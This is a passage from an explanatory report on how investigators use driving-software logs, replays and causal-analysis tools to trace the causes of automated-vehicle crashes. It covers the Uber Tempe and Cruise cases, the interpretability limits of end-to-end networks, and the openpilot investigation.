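| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Judges a collision imminent and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

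The software detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. She was about 350 feet away 5.6 seconds before impact, and a car at that speed needs about 92 feet to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed the system to use.

The failure was in predicting the woman's path. The software based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on a goal that depended on the object's label. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted until the next reading, the software could use some history again. It then predicted that the "vehicle" or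 "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, so neither prediction had the woman crossing in front of the car.

At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software again predicted that she would stay still. It planned a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that path no longer avoided her.

The system then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or braking that increased by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned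 to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### From messages to design faults

The NTSB identified specific faults by comparing the log with Uber's account of the design. The software discarded an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It also suppressed braking for one second and did not brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. Uber later changed all four behaviors.

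The log also shows why the car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact. It was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, following a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator with only an event data recorder might wrongly think that the software had detected the woman and braked too gently.

Engineers can also use the log to estimate how much each repair would help. Removing only the one-second delay, which looks like the most serious fault, would have had a limited effect. Braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the full 7 metres per second squared, and it had only 1.2 seconds left. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report on the same crash, records that Uber also raised the limit on how fast braking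 could increase from 5 to 20, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

Uber tested its repairs by running the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is encouraging, but Uber both ran the test and reported the result. The new version also contained all the repairs and other changes, so the result does not show which of them made the difference.

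The NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, another decision that no log message could have shown to be a fault. Uber did this partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated how its braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

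### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On the night of October 2, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in front of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

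Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. In January 2024, Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's report, with a redacted copy of Exponent's analysis attached, in a filing with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

The car initially stopped for about a twentieth of a second. Exponent traced its second movement to a series of errors. The software's record of the pedestrian's position did not match where she actually was at impact. The collision detection software relied on this record and wrongly registered a side impact. According to a Cruise recall notice, the location of an impact helps determine whether the company's cars stay still or pull over. After the supposed side impact, the software directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that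 lane, but the software's map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the position and moved the car forward.

Part of the log resembles the one from Tempe, because the software recognised the pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before impact. Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian, so the wrong label would not have changed what it did next.

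Exponent called the mistaken identification of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but it also found that correcting either one would probably have kept the car where it was. The log can show that both errors occurred and how each affected the next step, but calling one the root cause is a judgement. A good reason for Exponent's choice is the argument in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, that maps will inevitably contain errors and that such a system has to cope with them.

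The log also shows that the software finally stopped the car because the wheels were turning by different amounts, an effect of the pedestrian's body resisting the car's movement. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The software had not recognised that someone was underneath, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. It briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them.

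### Could the Cruise car have avoided her?

Exponent and Koopman used the same log but reached different conclusions about the first impact. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her if it had requested braking by then, but it did not do so until 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, while Koopman argued that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time.

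Both statements can be true. Exponent's figure allows for the delay in the brakes but leaves no time for the software to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake, so a system that waited for her to land in the lane would have had to respond instantly. Braking later than 0.78 seconds but earlier than the car did might still have reduced her injuries, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

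Koopman is more persuasive about the earlier warning. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's path, but not whether they would conflict with each other. Exponent also concluded that the failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter the lane contributed to the crash. As in Tempe, the readable predictions make it possible to identify a missing check in the software.

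### Changing a message to test a cause

Saying that the changing labels caused the Tempe crash implies that the car would probably have avoided the woman if the labels had been steady and correct. In a modular system, engineers can test that claim by changing a message, rerunning the later stages, and checking whether the crash still happens.

For the Tempe crash, an engineer could start by changing every label for the woman to "pedestrian" and rerunning the software with the rest of the recorded data unchanged. Because the label would stay the same, Uber's software would keep her earlier positions and could predict a crossing from her measured movement, even though it did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If the software predicts the crossing and brakes in time, the wrong labels were a cause of the crash. If the car still hits her in the rerun, correct labels alone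 would not have prevented the crash, and the engineer would look next at prediction and planning.

The engineer could then put the wrong labels back and correct only the predicted path, which might also prevent the crash. The two results would not conflict, because a crash can depend on several faults at once, and repairing any one of them may be enough to prevent it. The method can therefore identify several causes of the same crash, and someone still has to decide which one to repair or whom to hold responsible.

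Once the altered software brakes, the car is no longer where it was in the original drive, so the recorded sensor frames no longer show what its sensors would have detected. To continue the test, the engineer has to use a simulator, where the software's actions can change the scene.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) automates this procedure for crashes and other driving failures in simulation. The method replaces a suspect message with the one an ideal module would have sent, because deleting the message would leave the next module without the input it needs to work. A simulator can supply the ideal message because it has the true position and speed of every road user. If the failure disappears after the substitution, the original message was a cause.

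The search needs automating because driving software can produce more than 100 messages a second, and a single planning message can contain over 1,000 numbers. The tool identified the correct component and message every time on a set of real bugs from open-source driving software. On faults that Wan and colleagues inserted, it found the correct message in over 98% of cases, within 20 minutes.

These results are impressive, but the test conditions favour the method. After a real crash, investigators have no simulator record of everyone's true position on the road. They have to reconstruct those positions from lidar, video and physical evidence, and an error could lead them to misjudge whether a message was faulty. A bug with one known source is also easier to trace than a crash like the one in Tempe, where several design decisions combined.

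### Changing the scene, or checking it against rules

ROCAS, the 2024 method from Feng and colleagues, recreates the crash in a simulator from recorded positions, then looks for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents it. This gives two runs of the same software, one with the crash and one without. ROCAS compares the messages from the two runs to find the first module whose output differs, then searches that module's settings for one that would have prevented the crash. Searching only one module saves a lot of time, because Baidu's Apollo, a widely used open-source driving system, has more than 1,100 settings.

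In Feng and colleagues' roundabout example, removing the red truck prevented the emergency stop, so the truck was the trigger. Raising the braking threshold setting also prevented the stop, while raising the maximum speed setting made no difference. They tested ROCAS on 144 simulated cases covering 12 types of accident and report that it identified the responsible setting in each.

ROCAS searches for a cause among the settings, so it will tend to find one there even if a neural network's output was just as necessary for the crash. A change that prevents one crash in a rerun is also not necessarily a safe repair. A higher braking threshold, for example, might make the car slower to brake for a real red light.

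ACAV (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) examines an existing recording without altering messages to test them. It divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and discards the parts unrelated to the crash. It then checks the remaining frames against safety rules based on California's traffic laws and driver's handbook, and compares the car's planned movement with the movements of other road users to identify likely causes.

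In one example, ACAV cut a 17-second recording to the 4 seconds relevant to the collision. The car had overtaken one vehicle at an intersection after wrongly predicting what a second vehicle would do. By the time it predicted the second vehicle's path correctly and decided to yield, it was less than 14 metres away and travelling at 39 km/h, and the two collided. An engineer who looked only at the final decision would find that the planner was right to yield but did so too late.

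Sun and colleagues tested ACAV on Apollo 7.0 in the SVL simulator. It found at least one of five types of causal event in 103 of 110 crash recordings (93.64%). It also reported the vehicle as out of control 103 times. If it did so once per recording, that finding applied to nearly every crash and does little to distinguish one from another, which makes the overall percentage less informative. More specific findings were less common, such as 51 wrong trajectory predictions and 17 poor high-level planning decisions.

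A second test is better evidence because Sun and colleagues inserted faults into Apollo themselves, so they knew what was wrong with the software. They collected 1,206 crash recordings, and ACAV correctly identified causal events in 96.44% of the crashes triggered by prediction errors and 85.73% of those triggered by planning errors. But a rule broken shortly before a crash is not necessarily a cause. For example, a car may be going slightly too fast when it is hit by a driver it could not have avoided at any speed. Rerunning the drive with only that error corrected would help show whether it contributed to the crash.

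### Who supplies and interprets the logs

The Tempe and Cruise logs came from vehicles that their companies operated and studied. Uber had removed the Volvo's third row of seats to make room for computers and other equipment. The maker of a privately owned car has much less reason to store everything, as the two Ford crashes showed.

The companies also helped interpret the data. The NTSB's group on the Tempe car's automation consisted of one NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied a data summary and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which investigators used to build their timeline.

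Investigators could check part of this evidence independently. The car's speed and other motion data in Uber's log were consistent with the data from Volvo's modules. Video from two forward cameras confirmed that the woman was in the road, although she became visible in the footage only about two seconds before impact. But the Volvo modules had no copy of the labels and predicted paths, which mattered most for explaining the software's behaviour. There is no sign that Uber altered these records, and tampering is less likely because they reflected badly on Uber's own design.

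Cruise chose and paid the investigators. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Redactions in Exponent's analysis also prevent outsiders from checking some of its reasoning against the data, but its conclusions are still credible because they identify serious errors in its client's software.

Cruise's first account of the crash shows how a partial recording can mislead even the company that made it. Within minutes, staff had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. That night they drafted a press statement that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the pedestrian. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging. This longer video became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 a.m., after processing the rest of the car's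 data.

Regulators then depended on Cruise to show them that video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit, partly on the grounds that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video at its meetings with officials the day after the crash. But in three of those meetings, connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly and in full, and Cruise staff had not brought up the dragging.

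### Why the label changed

The Tempe log shows that the software kept changing its label for the woman, but not why. The classifier may have been trained on few examples with the unusual outline of a person pushing a bicycle. The fault may also have been in how the software combined data from its sensors, since it gave some sources priority over others and favoured recent observations.

The NTSB's report does not settle why the software failed to label her as a pedestrian. One passage attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers. Another explains that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The missing goal helps explain why the software predicted her path incorrectly, but it is not clear how it could have produced the label "vehicle" or "bicycle".

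Rerunning the later stages with the correct label could show that the wrong label mattered to the crash, but not why the classifier produced it. That explanation would have to come from inside the classifier. Uber made one useful repair without it. Its software now keeps an object's earlier positions even if the label changes. This makes the system less vulnerable to wrong labels, whatever their cause, but does not by itself make them less likely.

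## Why an end-to-end network leaves no readable record of its reasons

The labels in the Tempe log were wrong, but investigators could read them ("vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle") and follow what the later stages did with each one. An end-to-end network can drive without producing labels, so even a complete log of its outputs may contain only trajectories.

### From camera frames to a trajectory

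Training usually starts with recordings of people driving. Each example pairs the camera frames from the last second or so, the car's speed and its route with the path the human then drove. That path is often a short list of positions, such as one every half second for the next three seconds. The network has to produce the path from the other data, in roughly four steps:

1. The cameras supply each frame as a grid of pixel values.
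2. An encoder, the first part of the network, turns each patch of the image into a list of activations.
3. Further layers merge the lists from all the cameras and from earlier frames, often into a grid that represents the scene from above.
4. A decoder combines this grid with the speed and route and outputs the positions the car should reach.

The network does most of this work by multiplying activations by weights (numbers that training adjusts) and adding up the results. Suppose the network predicts that the car will travel 10 metres in the next half second, but the human driver slowed and travelled only 8. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the two-metre error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. Some developers continue the training in a simulator, where the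 network can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

If the human driver slowed for a pedestrian, the network has to use something in the image that predicts slowing, but training does not require it to compute a separate value for "pedestrian". An engineer can read every weight after training, but none of them contains a rule such as "brake for people in the road".

### Three ways to connect perception to planning

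Nearly all modern driving software uses neural networks somewhere, including modular systems. The designs differ in what reaches the planner.

| Design | What the planner receives | What a log could hold in readable form |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, with learned parts | Boxes, labels and predicted paths | All of these, and the trajectory |
| Jointly trained, with readable intermediate outputs | Mostly activations, which other parts of the network also turn into boxes and predicted paths | Boxes, predicted paths and the trajectory |
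| Direct | Activations | The trajectory or control commands |
| Direct, built on a vision-language model | Activations, and sometimes text the model has generated | The trajectory and any text |

A vision-language model is a network, trained on pictures and text, that can answer written questions about an image. Developers adapt such models to driving partly for their general knowledge about unusual scenes.

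*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, an influential early example of the jointly trained design. UniAD has separate parts for tracking road users, mapping lanes, predicting movements, forecasting which areas will be occupied, and planning. Hu and colleagues trained these parts together, so errors in the plan could also lead to changes in the weights used for perception.

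An investigator could read UniAD's boxes and predicted paths much like the messages in the Tempe log, but UniAD's planner doesn't use them. The parts of UniAD pass each other lists of activations, and a box is a readable translation of some of those activations. The planner works from the activations themselves and from the overhead grid. The occupancy forecast affects the planned path more directly, because a final step moves the path away from areas that the forecast marks as occupied.

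### What the developers say they use

Tesla, Wayve, Waymo and Nvidia describe systems that they train end to end, from sensor data to driving, but the systems differ in the readable outputs they can produce. The descriptions below are the companies' own.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, wrote in October 2025 that Tesla uses a single end-to-end network that takes in sensor data and produces steering and acceleration. He estimated that the network reduces about two billion pieces of input to these two outputs. He also said it can produce readable intermediate results, including objects, a three-dimensional map of occupied space, and plain-language explanations. However, a customer's car does not necessarily compute all of these results on every cycle, save them, or use them to choose the trajectory.

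Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also describes its system as end-to-end. Its 2024 research model, LINGO-2, generates driving commentary along with driving actions, but a research model is weak evidence of what a production car will store.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a mixed design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The system's parts exchange activations and can be trained together, but the system also produces structured outputs such as objects and road features. Waymo says it uses these outputs to check that the system is behaving safely while the car is driving. If so, an investigator with Waymo's logs could read some of the information that affected the car's trajectory. Waymo has also published EMMA, a research model that writes its trajectories as text, but Waymo's taxis do not run EMMA.

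Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short account of its reasoning and generates a trajectory. Nvidia has released a version of the model, so outsiders can test how the account relates to the trajectory. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its system for production cars runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a conventional safety system. An investigator would need to know which system controlled the car at each moment before the crash.

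### Three activations, two meanings

Saving every activation would not solve the problem. Suppose a network has three activations, A, B and C, and slows the car whenever A + B − C is greater than 1. An investigator would then have the saved values of A, B and C.

| Scene | A | B | C | A + B − C | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pedestrian at dusk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
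| Pedestrian at night | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Lamp post by day | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Empty road at dusk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road sign at night | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Only the combination A + B − C separates the scenes with a pedestrian from the others. No single activation does, because A is 2 for a pedestrian by day but also for a lamp post, and it is 0 for a pedestrian at night. B and C are just as ambiguous. The same activations also encode the light, since A − B is 2 by day, 0 at dusk and −2 at night.

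Now suppose the car hits a pedestrian at night and the saved activations are 0, 2 and 2. An investigator can calculate that A + B − C was 0 and that the network therefore did not slow the car. These are the same activations that a road sign produces at night. But the record does not show what raised C from 0 to 2 for this pedestrian. It might have been reflective clothing, an unusual posture or glare. C was calculated from activations in the previous layer, which have no labels either, and the same is true of every earlier layer back to the pixels.

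The example is also far easier than a real case because the table labels the scenes and includes the formula. In a real network, thousands of activations may feed each result, and nobody has a list of which combinations matter. Researchers use probes to search for these combinations, but finding one for "pedestrian" would not by itself prove that the planner used it.

### How much storage the activations would need

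By a rough estimate from its published design, UniAD's image encoder computes about 2.8 billion activations for each set of images from its six cameras. The encoder is based on ResNet-101, a standard network that computes about 16 million activations for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each UniAD image is 1,600 by 900 pixels, nearly 29 times as large.

At two bytes per activation, one set takes up about 5.6 gigabytes. A car that saved ten sets a second would need about 1.1 terabytes for 20 seconds, not counting the tracking, prediction and planning layers. Engineers could reduce the total by compressing the numbers or saving only some layers, but to save only some they would have to guess in advance which layers would matter.

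The six images take up only about 26 megabytes before compression, less than half a percent of the space the activations take up. Anyone with the images, the other inputs and the exact software can in principle recompute the activations, so a car has little reason to store them.

### Why the screen may not show what the car acted on

Many cars display nearby road users on a screen, and a driver or passenger may later testify about what was on it. In an end-to-end system, the display may come from a side branch of the network. The early layers compute one set of activations, which one branch turns into an object list for the screen and another turns into the trajectory. If the trajectory branch never receives the object list, deleting the list would not change how the car drives.

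A pedestrian on the screen does not prove that the planned path accounted for the pedestrian. The information is available in the shared layers, but the trajectory branch may have given it little weight. The augmented video in the Miami case left the same doubt, since it showed both a detected Tahoe and a planned path through the Tahoe.

An empty screen does not prove that the network failed to respond to a pedestrian. The display may leave out objects that have only just appeared or that fall below a confidence threshold, while the trajectory branch responds to the same weak activations, so a car could slow for a pedestrian it never displayed.

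The display still has some value as evidence. Both branches use the same early layers, so if the object list has contained a pedestrian for three seconds, a blocked camera is unlikely to explain the crash. An absent object can also be informative if the list feeds a safety check. In UniAD, for example, the final step cannot move the path away from an area that the forecast wrongly marks as empty. To judge how much weight to give a displayed object, an investigator needs a diagram of which outputs feed which parts of the system, and usually only the manufacturer has one.

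*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that produces a trajectory in response to one written prompt and detected objects or road layout in response to others. If an engineer gave such a model the images from a crash and asked for a list of objects, the model would generate a new answer to a different prompt from the one that produced the trajectory. It might list the pedestrian even though it had planned a path through her.

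### Braking for the wrong reason

A network that brakes correctly in nearly every test may still be responding to the wrong thing. It learns from whatever in the data predicts the human driver's actions, and some predictors accompany braking without being a reason for it. Researchers call this causal confusion.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so training does little to teach it about pedestrians. When the network itself is driving, it does not brake, because the light it relies on comes on only after braking has begun.

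The experiments used simple control tasks and video games rather than cars. In the games, the researchers added the player's previous action to the image as a visible symbol. Networks trained on these images predicted the expert's next action well but played worse than networks trained without the symbol. An accuracy test on recorded data would therefore have missed the fault.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem in simulated driving. In the training recordings, a car that was stopped at one moment was nearly always still stopped at the next. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it sometimes stopped and failed to start again. Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem by pushing it to rely more on the scene.

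More recent work suggests that the problem persists in larger networks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined networks trained on nuScenes, a public dataset in which about 74% of the driving is straight ahead. Networks that received the car's speed and similar measurements relied mainly on those to plan, and a simple network with no camera input achieved competitive scores. The scores measured how closely a planned path matched the human's, not whether a car could drive safely, and commercial developers train on far more varied data. But Elluswamy acknowledged in 2025 that Tesla also faces the hard problem of learning the true causes of driving actions without picking up false correlations.

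Causal confusion could also explain why the hypothetical car hit an unlit stopped vehicle at 70 mph. Its network may have learned to slow when the vehicle ahead shows brake lights, which would work in ordinary traffic but fail behind a vehicle with no lights on. A side branch might still have listed the stopped vehicle correctly. Or the network may have relied on the car's own steady speed and continued as before. The recorded trajectory would be the same in both cases, but the two faults would need different repairs.

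### Openpilot as a test of open code

Openpilot is a Level 2 system with public source code, so investigators should find it much easier to examine than other driving software if secrecy were the main obstacle. It runs on a device made by comma.ai, an American company, which owners fit to a car they already have. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports more than 325 compatible models.

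The software records video from the road-facing cameras, messages from the car's internal network, location and motion. It also logs some of the neural network's outputs, including its planned path and its estimate of the position and speed of any vehicle ahead. It uploads driving data to comma by default, but users can turn this off. Comma publishes the trained network along with the code, so an outsider can run it. Far less was available from the Ford crashes.

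On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened investigation PE26007 into openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports five crashes in which cars running openpilot hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others.

NHTSA's opening document, quoted by Lambert, says that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes" and "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This wording leaves open whether perception or planning failed. According to Infobae, the agency has yet to establish which combination of hardware and software was active in each of the five crashes. The investigation is at an early stage and may still answer these questions.

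Open code creates another problem because anyone can change it. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit an unoccupied police car in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, that was stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. Infobae reports that the device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. According to Lambert, Comma's crash report to NHTSA says only that the device appears to have been running third-party software.

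NHTSA suspects that modified software was involved in some of the other crashes. A modified version can change the driving rules, the limits on braking or the network itself, so comma's public code may not match what was running in the car. An investigator has to recover the exact version from the device before drawing any conclusion from the code.

An investigator with the right version of openpilot can use its readable parts to answer some questions that the Ford data left open. On some cars, the factory cruise control still sets the speed, so openpilot's network may have had no control over braking. On others, openpilot's standard mode uses conventional code to follow the vehicle ahead, while its Experimental mode also lets the network's plan affect the speed. If the vehicle ahead is missing from the log, that would largely explain why a car in standard mode did not brake. It would explain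 less in Experimental mode, because the network's plan could still have slowed the car.

The code can also reveal limits unrelated to perception. Openpilot generally cannot request more than 3.5 metres per second squared of braking. At that rate, a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 460 feet to stop, twice the distance it needs under hard braking. If openpilot detected a stopped vehicle 330 feet away and immediately requested the maximum, the car would still hit it at about 37 mph. An investigator could establish this from the code and the log without interpreting the network.

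The network is harder to explain. If its estimate for the vehicle ahead stayed near zero while the video clearly showed a police car, an investigator could run the public network on the video and obtain every activation, but with no labels for what each one represents. Flashing lights at night may have been rare in the training data, or the network may have relied on a cue that this car lacked. Comma does not publish all its training data, so an outsider cannot simply check.

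Comma's engineers have had to deal with such cues themselves. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator comma uses to train its driving networks, which shifts recorded images to show what the camera would have captured if the car had drifted off the human's path. The shift leaves small visual flaws that indicate how far the car has drifted, and a network can learn to steer by the flaws instead of the road. The engineers could identify this shortcut because they had built the simulator and knew what flaws it produced. An investigator looking at a police car in a crash video has no similar way to know which details the network used.

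Comma had warned about the kind of situation in these crashes. Its website says stopped vehicles in the lane can affect the cruise control's performance, according to Infobae. But its product page, *meet comma four*, advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have", a slogan NHTSA quotes in its opening document. NHTSA does not need to know why the network missed any particular vehicle to judge whether the warning was adequate and whether drivers were likely to rely on the system too much.

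## Re-running the software after a crash

Openpilot's network is public, so an outsider can run it on the video from a crash and obtain outputs that the device never saved. This is called replay, and in principle it works for any driving software. If the hypothetical car that hit a stopped vehicle at 70 mph saved its camera images but no object list, a replay could show whether its detector had listed the vehicle.

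Developers have used replay for years. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes a Waymo tool that replayed a drive in which the car had wrongly stopped for a pedestrian. The tool showed how updated software would have driven, with a dashed box marking the original car's position. Waymo wanted to know whether the new software did better, but an investigator has to reproduce the old software's mistake, which requires a much closer match to the original conditions.

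### What a replay needs

| Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data as the network received them | Compression removes a faint object that the network had detected |
| Memory carried over from earlier frames | The software treats a car that has just stopped as one that never moved |
| Calibration (the exact position and angle of each sensor) | An error of 1 degree in a camera's angle shifts an object 100 metres away by 1.75 metres, about half a lane |
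| Map, route and driver settings | With the lane's edge labelled correctly, the Cruise car would probably have stayed where it first stopped |
| Exact software version and weights | Uber's later software labelled the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian, which the original never did |
| Equivalent hardware | A faster computer processes frames that the car's own computer skipped |

A replay can differ from what happened in the car if the software starts without the memory it had on the road. According to the NTSB, the Ford Mach-E's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles when the Mach-E is traveling above 65 mph, but only if its sensors have never interpreted them as moving. Suppose a car ahead brakes to a halt three seconds before impact, but the recording covers only the last two seconds. During the drive, the software had tracked the car while it was moving, so the rule did not apply. In the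 replay, the software receives only images of a stopped car and ignores it. An investigator could then blame a design rule that played no part in the crash. To avoid this, the recording has to start early enough for the software to rebuild its memory, or the vehicle has to save that memory as well.

### Compressed and low-rate images

Twenty seconds of uncompressed video from eight one-megapixel cameras would take up about 4.8 gigabytes, so a carmaker that saves it will probably compress it. Ordinary video compression discards fine detail and small differences in brightness that people hardly notice.

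Those differences can matter at night. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, an unlit car might measure 19 and the road behind it 17. If the compression rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 8, both become 16 and the car disappears. Real compression rounds patterns across small blocks of pixels and usually does less damage, but faint objects are still the most likely to be degraded.

Compression can change the result even when the damage to the image isn't visible. Suppose the detector originally gave the car a score of 0.52, just above a threshold of 0.50, but gives it 0.47 in the compressed image. The replay would then show a missed vehicle, and the investigator would look for a fault in perception when the real fault was in planning. The replay could also detect a vehicle that the software originally missed, because compression smooths out camera noise that may have confused the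 detector. Investigators can estimate the risk by filming a similar scene at full quality, compressing the video in the same way, and comparing the software's outputs on the two versions.

Even before compression, saved video may differ from the network's input. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a document from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, mentions Tesla's public claim that "direct photon-counting" overcomes glare. If this means the network works from unprocessed sensor readings, ordinary video of a crash would lack some of the information the network used.

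Saving fewer images can also make the software confirm an object later in a replay than it did on the road. Suppose a tracker confirms an object only after three successive detections. At 30 frames a second, the third detection comes 0.07 seconds after the first, and a car at 70 mph travels about 7 feet in that time. At five frames a second, it comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and the car travels 41 feet. The software may misjudge speed as well if it assumes that the frames are a thirtieth of a second apart. An object that moves one metre between images saved five times a second is travelling at 5 metres per second, but the software would calculate 30. The six small road images that Ford's module saves, one second apart, would be almost useless for a replay.

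### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even with perfect inputs, a second run may not match the first, partly because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each result is rounded back to 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. The chips that run neural networks split long sums among many processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary between runs. The differences are usually tiny, so they matter mainly when a score is very close to a threshold.

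Timing can have a larger effect. If a new object list arrives a few milliseconds after the planner starts a cycle, the planner uses the previous list. An overloaded computer may skip a frame that an idle computer in a laboratory would process. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists rounding, event scheduling, image processing, message delays and the network's varying run time among the reasons identical tests of a small wheeled robot can end differently.

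In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in Apollo. They started with 6,158 simulated scenarios, of which 658 ended in a collision, and reran each one nine times. Each rerun reproduced 564 to 598 of the collisions, and only 471 (72%) happened in all nine. Apollo's planner always computes the same path from the same input, but messages reached it at slightly different times in each run, so its input changed.

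The researchers then ran the planner alone on the messages recorded in the first run, in their original order so that it could rebuild its memory. The recording did not show which messages the planner had used for each path, so their tool estimated this, favouring the most recent messages, and checked the new path against the recorded one.

| | Feeding the planner recorded messages | Rerunning the whole scenario |
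|---|---|---|
| Paths reproduced exactly, out of 231,463 | 224,888 (97%) | 1,116 on average (0.5%) |
| Paths reproduced to within about 7 metres, adding up the error along the path | 229,915 (99%) | 166,729 on average (72%) |
| Original failures reproduced in all nine reruns, out of 658 | 658 | 471 |

In the last row, the faulty path that led to the collision counts as a failure for the isolated planner, since a planner running by itself cannot collide with anything.

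An earlier study, *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), also found that many Apollo failures did not recur, and attributed this mainly to Apollo itself. Huai and colleagues' results suggest that a practical remedy is to log the messages and the time each module used them. Such logs can be small; Feng and colleagues needed about 30 megabytes for 30 seconds of a simulated drive.

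Replaying the planner requires an object list as input. If the car did not save that list, recovering it requires rerunning perception on the sensor data. Faults can also involve several modules. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes diagnosing faults in heavy-vehicle software from the recording alone. It cites a study of 221 robot software bugs in which failures often spanned several components, even when the repair changed only one file.

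### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

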